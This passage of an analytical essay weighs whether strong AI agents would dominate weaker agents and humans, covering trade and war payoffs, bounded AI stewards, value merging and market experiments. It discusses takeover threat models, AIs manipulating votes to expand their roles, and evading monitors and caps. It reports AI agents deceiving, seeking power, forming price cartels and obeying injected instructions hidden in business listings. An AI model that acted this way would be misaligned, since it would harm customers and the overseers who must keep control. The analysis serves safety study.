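Stronger agents might also leave weaker ones alone because trading with them is more profitable. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), gives an example with two imaginary countries. Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. If each makes 30 hot dogs and 30 buns for itself, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia makes extra buns and trades 30 of them for 15 Sylvanian hot dogs, Freedonia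 works 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

Both countries gain from trade even though Freedonia is better at everything. Economists call this *comparative advantage*. Sylvania's disadvantage is smallest in making hot dogs, so if it makes them, Freedonia can spend more time making buns.

Yudkowsky objects that this arithmetic assumes both sides continue to exist. When cars replaced horses, horses could still pull carts, but their work was not always worth the hay they ate, and many were sent to glue factories. Europeans could also have grown richer by trading with Native Americans, but they gained more by taking the land.

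A human body runs on about 100 watts, or 2.4 kilowatt-hours a day. Suppose a robot can do a person's daily work with 1 kilowatt-hour, and its owner is short of energy. The owner gains by hiring the person for any wage below 1 kilowatt-hour, and the person is better off with that wage than with nothing, but it is too little to keep the person alive. If the person's food comes from land that the owner could cover with solar panels, the owner gains even more by taking the land.

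Like Benson-Tilsen and Soares, Yudkowsky was answering people who think resources are too plentiful for superintelligences to need Earth's. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose about 4.5 parts in ten billion of its energy by leaving a gap for Earth. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who had $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but that alone gives him no reason to pay. Selling him a biscuit for $77 wouldn't work either if he could buy the same biscuit for less elsewhere.

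Some AIs might be content with very little, but Yudkowsky argues that if an AI went off to the woods with one small solar panel and bothered nobody, its developer would count it as a failure and build another.

Sparing Earth would lose the AI so little sunlight that even slight concern for people could be reason enough to do it, as the essay accepts. A small risk in attacking people could also be reason enough. If the AI thought an attack had a one-in-a-billion chance of losing it everything, its expected loss would be about twice what it could gain from Earth's sunlight. By the time it could build around the Sun, though, the risk might be smaller than that, and leaving people alone might also be risky if they could build a rival. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore strongest for an AI that has already won. It doesn't show that an AI would attack while people could still do it serious damage.

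### Making peace worth more than war

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) addresses that earlier period, when AI systems are powerful enough to threaten people but not yet sure of winning. Under present law, an AI is its developer's property. If its goals differ from the developer's, it can expect the developer to switch it off or retrain it. This gives the AI a reason to strike first, and it gives people who understand the AI's situation a reason to do the same.

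Salib and Goldstein assign values to the possible outcomes for two sides that can attack each other. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each instead of 3,000.

Promising never to switch the AI off wouldn't solve this, they argue, because keeping the promise would require people to give something up, and the AI would expect them to break it. If the AI were growing stronger, people would also be tempted to attack while they still could. A contract not to fight wouldn't help either, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it.

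One proposal would give AI systems rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. An AI could then sell a vaccine design for some computing time, and a court could enforce the bargain. In the proposal's model, each exchange gives both sides a payoff of 3, so after 1,667 exchanges each has more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking. An AI with property would also have something to lose, so fines could deter it from other offences.

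Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, and say that including it would generally just mean more exchanges would be needed. But if later gains count for less, the total may never reach 5,000. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, one exchange a day forever is worth about 10,400 in total, but one a month is worth only about 340. Peace therefore depends on how much the two sides trade and how patient they are. A patient AI, the most worrying kind in the argument for dominance, would have more reason to keep trading.

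Two other features of the model favour peace. The prize for attacking stays at 5,000 while both sides grow richer, although in practice an attacker could seize some of the other's new wealth. The model also has no fixed last exchange, as Salib and Goldstein point out. If both sides knew when human work would become worthless to the AI, people would expect the AI to attack then, because it would have no future trade to lose, and they might attack first. Even without a known date, peace can break down, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too.

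Salib and Goldstein cite some evidence that trade reduces violence among people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But these groups had similar abilities and each could live on what it earned, so the studies provide little evidence about a group that might stop earning enough to buy food.

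Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy might seize the world's power supply and let people starve. They are more hopeful about an AI short of computer chips, which people don't need to live. If chip time is valuable enough, the AI may pay people well to maintain its servers, even if it could do the job better itself. The more it can achieve with each chip, the more it gains by hiring people and saving its chip time for other work. They add that a very capable AI might end its energy shortage by building fusion reactors. But an AI with plenty of energy could also build more chips and more robots to maintain them, so a chip shortage would protect people only while the AI found it hard to make more.

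Because war destroys resources, people have some protection even without trade. In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources, and each side would have an even chance of winning. Each side would get 40 per cent of the original total on average by fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gives them more than that.

This protection weakens as the AI becomes more likely to win and war becomes less destructive. In the same calculation, if the AI had a 95 per cent chance of winning, it would expect 76 per cent of the total from a war and people would expect 4 per cent, so a peaceful division might leave people between 4 and 24 per cent. If the AI were 99.9 per cent sure of winning and war destroyed only 1 per cent, it would accept no division that left people more than about 1.1 per cent. Whether people could live on that depends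 on how large the total is and what their share contains.

People might make war less attractive by threatening to destroy whatever an attacker wanted, like a retreating army that burns its own crops. Salib and Goldstein think an AI would have to be extremely powerful to ignore such losses and have no use for human work. They concede that granting or withholding rights would make no difference with such an AI. They would deny AI systems any right to improve themselves, copy themselves without oversight or keep their abilities private, because each of these could quickly leave an AI with nothing to gain from peace.

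## Whether rules and mergers can hold back the strongest agent

The limits Salib and Goldstein want on AI systems, such as a ban on unsupervised copying, help only while somebody can enforce them. Audrey Tang's proposal depends even more on such limits, because it aims to stop any AI from becoming strong enough to dominate. Much of Tang's disagreement with plex is about whether the limits can last.

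### A federation of local stewards

In *⿻ Plurality & 6pack.care*, Tang uses the name *kami* for the AI systems she wants, after the Shinto spirits that each look after a single river, forest or old tree. A river's kami has no ambition to run the forest. Tang doesn't expect AI systems to stay within such limits by nature, so engineers would have to give each system a cap on its resources, an expiry date and a pact not to expand. Each system would also need a new democratic decision before taking on a wider role.

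The stewards would join a federation with shared rules for dealing with each other, much as countries agree on trade law. Under a second principle, *subsidiarity*, the most local steward that can solve a problem would handle it. A steward that models a continent's climate would be larger than one that runs an irrigation system, but it could bring others together only temporarily and would have no permanent authority over them.

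Some alignment researchers think that a task as hard as curing cancer needs a long-range planner. Tang would divide the work, with one steward simulating how proteins fold and another sharing knowledge between laboratories. No steward would have the open-ended goal of curing cancer. But people or an AI would still have to decide which experiments matter most. People may slow the work down, and an AI may need the long-range planning that Tang wants to avoid.

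Tang's best evidence comes from Taiwan, where fake videos of the businessman Jensen Huang were luring people into investment scams. The government sent text messages to 200,000 people, and 447 citizens then discussed the problem in groups of about ten. Their proposals, which included making platforms repay victims in full, won more than 85 per cent support, and changes to the law passed within months. When Shapira and Tang debated AI risk on Shapira's online show, *Doom Debates*, Tang explained that an AI now catches familiar scams, so people mostly need to report new kinds. A society can evidently agree on rules quickly and use AI to enforce them. However, the scammers were people, so the case is weak evidence of how rules would work against opponents far more capable than those who make them.

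### Becoming part of a larger agent

Tang also hopes that stronger agents might incorporate weaker ones instead of displacing them. Biologists call this kind of merger between organisms *symbiogenesis*. For example, more than a billion years ago, a cell took in a bacterium whose descendants became mitochondria, the parts of our cells that release energy from food. Tang told plex about a new theory of symbiogenesis by Blaise Agüera y Arcas, an AI researcher at Google. As she described it, the combined system can look like a singleton from outside and multipolar from inside.

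Tang's other source was "organic alignment", an approach from Emmett Shear's company Softmax that tries to train groups of AI agents to cooperate. Her example in the debate with Shapira was a family of four planning a trip. If each person consults an AI that flatters them, they may quarrel and go on separate trips, but an AI that has learned to help groups might find a plan they all like. Tang also hoped to test ideas about takeover in simulated worlds. plex thought such experiments could be useful, but warned that a very capable system that knows it can defeat people may behave differently from a small one in a simulation.

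plex's main objection was that incorporated humans would become irrelevant. Larger agents that reduced the human part in their decisions would beat those that kept it, because human input would only slow them down. Tang replied that mitochondria still have agency in some sense, and that the larger cell represents them.

The history of mitochondria gives plex some support. Their ancestors had thousands of genes, but human mitochondria have 37, because the rest disappeared or moved to the cell's nucleus. Nearly all complex cells have kept their mitochondria because they still need them. An exception is *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism that has lost its mitochondria completely. It gets energy in other ways and uses genes from bacteria for another essential job that mitochondria usually do.

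Tang and Shapira had a similar argument about apples. Shapira compared humanity to someone clinging to a plane as it takes off, and Tang answered that the apple could be inside the plane. She cited the historian Yuval Harari's argument that crops domesticated farmers, although farmers act thousands of times faster than crops grow. Shapira replied that today's apples are very different from their ancestors, and that people might one day print apples without seeds. Tang agreed that if people optimised only for an apple's taste or shape, everything else about it could be lost. Being part of a larger agent therefore protects people only as long as that agent needs them or values them for more than their usefulness.

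### Limits on agents that change themselves

A steward with a local goal may achieve it best by acting outside its own area. A river depends on rain, the forest upstream and the farms that draw water from it, so a capable river steward would have reason to influence all of them. Its resource cap and its pact not to expand would then make its goal harder to achieve.

plex doubts that such limits would survive in a fairly powerful system with some control over its own development. The system would tend to seek clearer thinking and more influence, and so become a very powerful one. It might also lose its limits by accident. plex imagined one version of the AI model Claude building the next and removing something that had made it friendly. A few versions later, the result could be a far more capable system that cared much less about people.

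A small chance of error adds up over many versions. If each version has a 99 per cent chance of passing its limits on intact to the next, the chance that they survive 100 versions is about 37 per cent. With a 99.99 per cent chance each time, it rises to about 99 per cent. At one version a year, 100 versions take a century, but at one a week they take less than two years.

Tang's answer was to proceed one step at a time. She and plex agreed that social media recommendation systems may already influence what people ask for, and that nobody should move on to much stronger systems before learning to align these. Communities would then use well-aligned systems to coordinate better, and only then introduce stewards. The rules at each step would have to withstand manipulation, even by a coalition of otherwise well-behaved members.

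The rule that a steward needs fresh democratic approval is especially open to manipulation. plex argued that a powerful AI with any preferences of its own could choose what it told people so that they would ask for what it wanted. A steward that wanted a larger role could get voters to approve one without breaking any rules.

### Whether limits cost money

Companies might remove the limits even if AI systems never resisted them. plex expects less bounded systems to earn more, because many customers would like to tell an AI to build them a billion-dollar company and let it work out how. Tang thinks bounded systems can offer better returns, and that investors would treat unbounded ones as irresponsible if everyone knew this.

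Whether the strongest agent can be held back depends partly on who pays for accidents. Suppose a bounded system earns a company £100 million a year. An unbounded one earns £120 million but has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing £5 billion of damage. If the company had to pay for all the damage, the unbounded system would be worth only £70 million a year on average. But if the company can lose at most £1 billion before it goes bankrupt, the unbounded system is worth £110 million a year to it on average, so the company makes more by taking the risk.

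Liability rules like Taiwan's can therefore favour bounded systems when companies can afford to pay for the damage. They work less well for the disasters that worry plex, because no company could pay for the loss of human control.

### The Freon comparison

Tang asked plex why, if profit always favours the more dangerous product, people stopped making Freon. Freon is a brand name for chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in fridges and spray cans that damaged the ozone layer. plex answered that manufacturers had fairly good and inexpensive replacements and were under enough pressure to switch. plex added that nobody has held back a technology of anything like AI's economic and strategic importance. Tang replied that the replacements weren't ready, and that the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on these gases, set deadlines that forced companies to develop them.

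Tang is right about the order of events. The chemical company DuPont looked for substitutes in the 1970s, stopped around 1980 when regulation seemed less likely, and started again in 1986. The treaty first required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Governments agreed on a complete phase-out only in 1990, and in 1992 moved the deadline for rich countries to 1996. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and a fund helped poorer members pay for the change.

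But plex is right that replacing CFCs was cheap. CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue, and the company could sell the substitutes, which kept fridges just as cold. A bounded AI, by contrast, can't do everything an unbounded one can, and a competitor may most want the things it can't do.

The treaty could also survive some cheating. Emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, began to rise again after 2012. Scientists reported the rise in 2018, others traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions soon fell. The illegal production delayed the recovery of the ozone layer by some time, but it didn't give the producers power over anyone else. An unbounded AI might, within a few years, give its owner or itself enough power to ignore a treaty against it.

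In the debate with Shapira, Tang argued against leading with a plan for an AI off switch, using Freon as an example. She said a campaign to stop refrigeration would have failed, whereas better measurements and new gases made it possible to phase out the old ones. For AI, she proposed switching to designs whose inner workings people can inspect. Shapira objected that experts would have given the ozone layer decades, while many expect dangerous AI within a few years. Tang also accepted that people might refuse to switch even if they knew better designs existed, in which case, she said, "we're certainly doomed".

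### Noticing a rule-breaker

plex thinks AI agreements would be hard to police because breaking them is a matter of degree. A company can make its system slightly less bounded than its rivals' and gain a slight advantage. Finding out how far it has gone costs much more than hiding it.

Suppose inspectors can detect a system only if its unboundedness is at least 10 per cent above the average. If every company updates its system to just below that threshold, the average rises by nearly 10 per cent with each round of updates and roughly doubles after eight, without any company being caught. A fixed limit would prevent this drift, but only if inspectors could measure unboundedness directly instead of comparing companies with each other.

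Tang suggested public dashboards that show what people want and how polarised they are, so everyone can see when AI systems start to work against them. plex expected these to help for a while, but a capable system might eventually learn to keep the published figures looking good while conditions got worse in ways nobody was measuring. Because AI abilities may grow exponentially, even a large improvement in monitoring might not gain people much time.

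The faster a rule-breaker grows, the sooner inspectors must catch it. Suppose a federation has 100 stewards, each capped at 10 units of power, and one secretly ignores its cap. If it grows by 10 per cent a year, it has 11 units after a year, and the other 99 can easily stop it. If it doubles every month, it has about 41,000 units after a year, while the others still have 990 between them.

### When defence is easier than attack

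One reader of Tang's essay objected that a world of bounded AIs isn't an equilibrium, because any group of AIs that drops its limits gains a huge advantage. Tang agreed that this is true where attack is easier than defence. She plans to change those conditions so that a bounded community can hold out against a more ambitious rival.

To test this with the same federation, suppose again that the rule-breaker starts with 10 units and doubles every month, while the others keep to their caps but fight together. An attacker needs three times the defender's power to win if defence is easier, but only a third of it if attack is easier.

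| Conditions | The federation can stop the rule-breaker until | The rule-breaker can defeat the federation after |
|---|---|---|
| Defence is easier | 330 units (5.0 months) | 2,970 units (8.2 months) |
| Neither is easier | 990 units (6.6 months) | 990 units (6.6 months) |
| Attack is easier | 2,970 units (8.2 months) | 330 units (5.0 months) |

Easier defence protects the federation for another 1.6 months, but it also protects the rule-breaker, so the federation has 1.6 months less to stop it. Between 5.0 and 8.2 months, neither side can defeat the other. If attack is easier instead, whoever strikes first in that period wins, so both sides have a reason to strike early.

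At a growth rate of 10 per cent a year, the stand-off would last about 23 years instead of three months. The federation might use that time to persuade the rule-breaker to come back, or to let its own members grow. But stewards that can drop their caps in an emergency are no longer strictly bounded, and an ambitious one would have a reason to claim an emergency.

Tang told plex that the problem would be almost trivial in a world where defence was easier than attack. Since that isn't yet true everywhere, she would establish the rules first in communities that can defend themselves, then rely on the larger players to extend them to areas where attack is easier. In the debate with Shapira, she said people could use advanced AI for defence, for example to write software with a proof that nobody can hack it. She also expected a period when attack would be easier, during which people would have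 to contain small failures and learn from them, as Taiwan learned from SARS before COVID.

### Access in return for obeying the rules

A third commenter on Tang's essay proposed giving AI systems a reason to accept limits. A group of people and machines working together might know far more than any one system. It could offer an AI access to this collective intelligence only if the AI followed certain rules. The AI would agree because joining would be an easier way to gain power than working alone.

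One commenter suspected that a single enormous network would need a lot of energy to keep learning from experience, so many smaller, specialised learners might do better. Self-improvement might then be a collective process, like science, in which no single system could get far ahead by itself.

Whether an AI keeps such a bargain depends on what it could do alone. Suppose its power would grow by 5 per cent a year alone or 8 per cent with access, and following the rules reduces its growth by one percentage point. It gains by joining, because its power then grows by 7 per cent a year instead of 5. Once it can grow by more than 7 per cent alone, it gains by leaving. The threat of exclusion is also weak if the AI can copy what the group knows before it leaves, so the group has to keep producing new knowledge that the AI can't produce itself.

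People are safe only if the group also continues to need its human members. A capable AI might form a group with copies of itself, or join one with only AI systems.

### When AI systems merge their goals

A group of AI systems might even become a single agent. In the *value handshake* that plex described, they would combine their goals into one and pursue it together. If a paperclip AI and a staple AI of equal strength fought, each would expect to get less than half of the total, because fighting would use up resources, as in Salib and Goldstein's example of war. Both would do better by building a joint successor that gives each goal half, and neither would have to keep putting resources into weapons.

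The way they combine their goals matters, because a simple weighted sum could leave one side with nothing:

joint goal = 0.6 × paperclips + 0.4 × staples

If a unit of metal makes one of either, an agent that maximised this sum would make only paperclips, since each adds 0.6 and each staple only 0.4. Using logarithms avoids the problem:

joint goal = 0.6 × ln(paperclips) + 0.4 × ln(staples)

The successor would now use 60 per cent of the metal for paperclips and 40 per cent for staples. Similarly, if human welfare had a weight of 0.001 in a simple sum, people might get nothing, but reserving a thousandth of a vast total of resources for them could give them plenty.

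plex expects this bargain to leave people out, partly because they couldn't easily take part in it. AI systems might be able to inspect each other's code to check that a promise was sincere, which people can't do with their own minds. And if people can't do the AIs any serious harm, the AIs don't need their consent.

However, people wouldn't have to take part in the bargain themselves if one of the AIs cared about them. An AI with 5 per cent of the total power could ask for 5 per cent of the resources and use them to look after people. Supporting a fixed number of people would take only a small part of a large power's resources, so even an AI with a minor share might protect them. The other AIs might exploit its concern by threatening those people, but they would also have reason to keep a bargain that spared them a war.

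### A protective order that could last

The Culture is plex's example of a merger that protects people, because its Minds jointly enforce their shared values. A federation that could enforce its rules as reliably would also be a singleton in Bostrom's sense. One commenter on Tang's essay illustrated why a federation might need such power with a community whose AI has persuaded its members to value suffering and kill people on an assembly line. The federation would be protecting an atrocity if it barred the other stewards from intervening. But if it allowed them to, somebody would have to decide which disagreements justify intervention, and the cruel community might claim the same right against its neighbours. Subsidiarity doesn't resolve this, because the two sides disagree about whether there is a problem to solve.

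A protective order would also have to resist the pull toward power-seeking. In "Pythia", plex hopes that such an order could be *metastable*, meaning it would last a very long time even though a more stable state exists. Diamond, for example, is less stable than graphite at ordinary pressure, but it turns into graphite too slowly for anyone to notice.

Suppose an AI has a one-in-a-million chance each year of drifting permanently away from its values. On average, it would keep them for a million years. To keep the risk to 1 per cent over 10 billion years, it would need to cut the yearly chance to about one in a trillion. It could also keep improving its checks against drift. If its chance of failure were 1 per cent in the first year and halved every year after that, its total risk would never exceed 2 per cent, however long it lasted.

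Keeping several copies would help. If three copies each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of going wrong on any day, and any two that agreed could repair the third, the chance of two or more going wrong on the same day would be about three in a million. This assumes the copies fail independently, but a flaw in the original design, or a bad argument that persuaded one copy, might affect all three.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and others have put forward proofs that nobody can fully control or verify advanced AI. plex thinks most of these proofs concern arbitrarily powerful systems or programs in general, and may not apply to one program that people chose because it was unusually easy to understand. Similarly, no method can tell for every possible program whether it will eventually stop, but it's easy to prove that many particular programs will.

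The same checks would also preserve mistakes. Another of Tang's commenters worried that any AI steward that lasted would have learned to stop people from abolishing or reforming it. Tang replied that communities should be able to rewrite their steward's rules whenever their values change. That would let communities correct mistakes, but it would also give a manipulative AI a way to change the rules.

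### What Tang and plex agree on

By the end of their conversation, plex and Tang both wanted a stable system at the top that would prevent disasters and leave people and other agents free to flourish within it. They also both thought a society would have succeeded if it could recognise that it couldn't build the next system safely, and then stop. plex saw Tang's methods for finding common ground as a promising way to get closer to that. But plex still expected people to need an alignment theory that works at any level of power before they build strong AI agents, while Tang put more trust in practice with local systems.

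AI companies' attempts to slow down in 2026 give some early evidence about whether competitors can coordinate. An older proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, described four versions of a joint pause, from a voluntary one that relied on public pressure to one required by law. A policy expert told Fortune (2026) that many people who signed a July letter on pacing AI wanted the option to slow down later, not a pause now. In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to place independent evaluators inside companies, agree on limits among companies in democracies, and seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators and OpenAI promised to do the same, but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that rival companies' leaders did not endorse the whole plan in their replies. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry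 Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump refused to slow down and that a Chinese state newspaper called the plan an attempt to hold China back. Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that by November Anthropic had begun working with evaluators and a voluntary White House accord had recommended similar steps to other companies. He was by then calling for laws that would include speed limits on AI self-improvement, though he still considered a pause infeasible. Evaluators inside companies would make cheating harder to hide, which is part of what plex doubted anyone could do easily. But the companies have been much more willing to accept evaluators than a binding limit on their speed.

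## What happens when strong and weak AI agents compete

How much anyone needs limits on the strongest AI systems depends partly on what those systems gain when they compete with weaker ones. Researchers have started to measure this by putting AI agents of unequal ability in the same market, negotiation or game. For the argument about dominance, three things matter in each experiment:

- whether the stronger agent gained more than the weaker one
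- whether it used its gains to gain faster, which is the recursive step
- whether the weaker agent lost in absolute terms, rather than just gaining less

In most of these studies, the stronger model is the newer or larger one. The agents usually start with the same amount of money, so the studies compare ability rather than existing power.

In early work from 2022, Edouard Harris extended Turner and colleagues' measure of POWER to two agents on a small grid. One stood for a human and the other for an AI that learns much faster. When their goals were unrelated, positions that gave the AI more power tended to give the human less. This suggests that conflict can arise without hostility. However, the agents could not accumulate resources, so a lead could not grow.

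### Bargaining over colleagues' belongings

In December 2025, Anthropic let AI agents trade the belongings of 69 of its employees. Claude interviewed each person about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each person's agent then bargained in the office chat system with a $100 budget, without consulting anyone.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) compares four parallel versions of this market. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest. Only one of the all-Opus versions led to real exchanges, and it produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

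| Measure | Advantage of Opus over Haiku | Chance of a gap at least this large if the models were equal |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | About 2 more | 0.1 per cent |
| Price when selling | $2.68 higher | 3.0 per cent |
| Price when buying | $2.45 lower | 1.5 per cent |
| Probability that a listed item sells | 6.6 percentage points higher | 5.7 per cent |

The median price was $12, so a difference of $2.50 is considerable. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. The agents chose their own trading partners, so part of the price advantage may come from finding better opportunities rather than from bargaining.

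Participants hardly noticed the difference between the two models' deals. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be chance. People can catch up by switching to a better agent, but only if they know theirs is worse. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no reliable effect.

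Haiku's users generally gained, but less than they could have. The owner of the broken bike, for example, would still have had $38 for it. The experiment couldn't test the recursive step, because the market lasted a week and agents couldn't spend their winnings on becoming better negotiators.

### Haggling over a fixed sum

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models haggle over 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and property. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which another model had estimated. Each model played buyer and seller against every other model and against itself. A lower price saved the buyer money and reduced the seller's profit by the same amount.

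To measure how much a weaker agent costs its user, Zhu and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1, one of the best negotiators, as the strong model. They compared prices in 39 cases in which every pair of models reached a deal. The table shows how three weaker models did against DeepSeek-R1, compared with two copies of DeepSeek-R1 negotiating with each other.

| Weaker model | When it buys | When it sells |
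|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Pays 2 per cent more | Gets 14 per cent less |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Pays 2 per cent more | Gets 8 per cent less |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Pays 1 per cent more | Gets 7 per cent less |

Zhu and colleagues describe the sellers' figures as lost earnings, but they are falls in the selling price, so profit would fall by a larger percentage. If a product costs the seller $80 and would normally sell for $100, a price 14 per cent lower cuts the profit from $20 to $6. The average price was about $1.4 million, so these percentages mostly reflect the most expensive products.

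OpenAI's o3 negotiated the best prices as both buyer and seller, but it closed relatively few deals. GPT-4.1 earned the highest total profit as a seller, about 13 times that of GPT-3.5. An agent that negotiates better prices can therefore still earn less if it closes fewer deals.

Some weak agents lost money in absolute terms. Qwen2.5-7B broke its instructions and sold below cost in 7.9 per cent of cases, compared with 0.5 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. It did so most often when the buyer's budget was too small to cover the cost, though it could have refused the sale. A simple program that blocked any sale below cost would have prevented these losses, however skilled the buyer was.

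In other negotiations, both sides can gain from a better agent. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) measures how much of the total possible gain from a supply-chain deal the buyer and seller achieve together. Basic models achieved 91.0 per cent, mid-range models 96.4 per cent and the most capable models 98.9 per cent. If two basic agents split their gains equally, each gets 45.5 per cent of the possible total. An agent with 47 per cent of the most capable models' gains would get more, about 46.5 per cent of the possible total. A stronger agent could therefore take the larger share and still leave its partner better off, if its skill raised the total by enough.

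### Fast offers and high prices

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which some agents shop for customers and others sell for restaurants or contractors. It mainly compared markets run with different models, so its results are only indirect evidence about how strong and weak agents fare in the same market. Still, they suggest that a simple agent that answers at once could beat a cleverer one that takes longer to prepare a better offer. Shopping agents accepted the first offer they received 60 to 100 per cent of the time and hardly ever accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that replying first made a business 10 to 30 times as likely to get the order.

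Newer models didn't always shop better. When a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the total benefit to customers fell by 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4, but by only 4 per cent with the older GPT-4o.

But GPT-4o was much easier to deceive. Some businesses hid instructions in their descriptions, such as an order to choose them regardless of the alternatives. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by these tricks, while GPT-4o and two small open models often sent all their payments to the dishonest business. This could leave customers worse off than if they had bought nothing. For example, someone who pays $20 for a meal worth $40 to them gains $20, but they lose the $20 if the agent buys a meal that lacks something they need.

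Competing sellers may also do better by keeping prices high together. When two firms sell identical goods and every customer buys from the cheaper one, competition should push their profits close to zero. In one 300-round run in *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), two AI agents instead stayed near the price a monopolist would charge. One agent matched its rival's price in two-thirds of the rounds and undercut it by the smallest possible amount in the rest. It took 66 per cent of the profit, about what one would expect from getting half the sales when it matched and all of them when it undercut.

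The two agents' designers had set them up differently, but it isn't clear that they differed in ability, and this was a single run. Even so, the agent with 34 per cent of the profit earned far more than it would have under real competition, and customers paid for both agents' profits.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) tested agents of different ability by pairing a model with 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, with one that had 14 billion. The pair kept prices nearly as high as equal models did but took much longer to reach them. One agent led and the other followed. A stronger agent may therefore gain more by working with a weaker rival than by driving it out, but people outside the arrangement, such as customers, would still lose out.

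### A year of running vending machines

An early advantage can grow only if agents keep some of what they gain, as they can in Vending-Bench 2, a test by the start-up Andon Labs. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year and has to deal with stock, prices, daily fees and dishonest suppliers. It starts with $500 and can spend its early earnings on more stock. In the Arena version, several models compete in the same place and can email each other, trade and send money.

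TechFeed reports the results of an Arena round on 24 July 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Claude Opus 5 with $7,000 and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with $3,200, but all three made money. Claude Opus 5 had averaged $11,182 over five runs on its own, the best score on the leaderboard. Against competitors it earned over a third less and came second, although its $400 gap behind GPT-5.6 Sol in a single round may be luck.

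Final balances can't show whether an agent's earlier gains helped it earn more later. GPT-5.6 Sol could have reached $7,400 by making a steady $18.90 a day, and Kimi K3 could have reached $3,200 by making a steady $7.40 a day, without either using its gains to grow faster. They could also have reached those totals by reinvesting at different rates of return. Daily balances would help distinguish these two explanations, but researchers would still need to show that having more money caused the faster growth.

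Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview all behaved deceptively and sought power in Vending-Bench. Claude Fable 5 behaved more like those three models than Opus 4.8 did. However, Andon Labs' instructions have told models to do whatever it takes to maximise their balance, so this is weak evidence of what a model would do when given an ordinary task.

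Restraint may put agents at a disadvantage in this setting. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 joined fewer price cartels than earlier Claude models and showed no sign of their deceptive behaviour, but performed worse both alone and in the Arena. Its restraint could explain the weaker performance, but so could other differences between the models.

### When attention attracts more attention

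AI agents that already have influence over other agents can gain more of it more easily. *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) studied this in networks of 100 AI agents that answered questions or debated. In the question-answering task, each agent had only part of the evidence, so it needed help from others. Agents asked others to connect by writing them messages, and each recipient decided how strong the connection should be. Types of agent that already had many connections became more likely to attract new ones.

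Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the recursive step, but its rules produced part of the effect, because the program running it introduced agents of the more prominent type to others more often. Zhang and Krishnamurthy also proved that, in their model, each type's prominence settles at a stable level, so a lead can last without continuing to grow.

The more capable type didn't always take the lead. Larger models often became central when they competed with smaller ones from the same family. In other networks, the roles that the researchers had assigned put weaker models at the centre, and false claims then spread more widely. The connections measured how much agents communicated and how much effort they put in, so a central position doesn't show that an agent could make others do anything.

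Moltbook, a discussion site where AI agents write the posts, offers a much larger population but weaker evidence. PropensityLabs' *Power Seeking Agents Are Winning on MoltBook* examined the site's 1,000 most upvoted posts and flagged 93 as power-seeking. Most of these proposed new rules or structures that would give agents more authority. The 65 agents that wrote the flagged posts made up 0.52 per cent of the site's agents but had received 64 per cent of all upvotes.

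A language model flagged the posts and may have made mistakes. The sample also contained only very popular posts, so anyone flagged was bound to be popular. The flagged posts had about 1.5 times as many upvotes as the others, which would give them roughly 13 per cent of the sample's total. The flagged authors must therefore have got most of their 64 per cent from other posts, which may have had nothing to do with power.

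Upvotes don't give an agent control over the site. One agent, which posted as a senator and promised coordination without human oversight, wrote 23 per cent of the flagged posts. Its owner may have told it to play that part. PropensityLabs looked for signs that agents copied power-seeking posts after seeing them, and found none. The data don't show which agents were more capable, so they can't show whether strong agents gained at the expense of weak ones.

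### People as the weaker side

In all of these experiments, AI agents competed with other AI agents. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) instead compared AI systems with human experts. The AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

That is a large gap in a skill that matters for the dispute between plex and Tang. A system this persuasive might convince voters to approve a larger role for it, as plex fears. But an agent that raises more money for a charity doesn't keep the money, so the result doesn't show that persuasion helps an agent extend its lead. It also doesn't show that the donors were worse off, since they may have been glad to give.

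### How to test whether a lead feeds on itself

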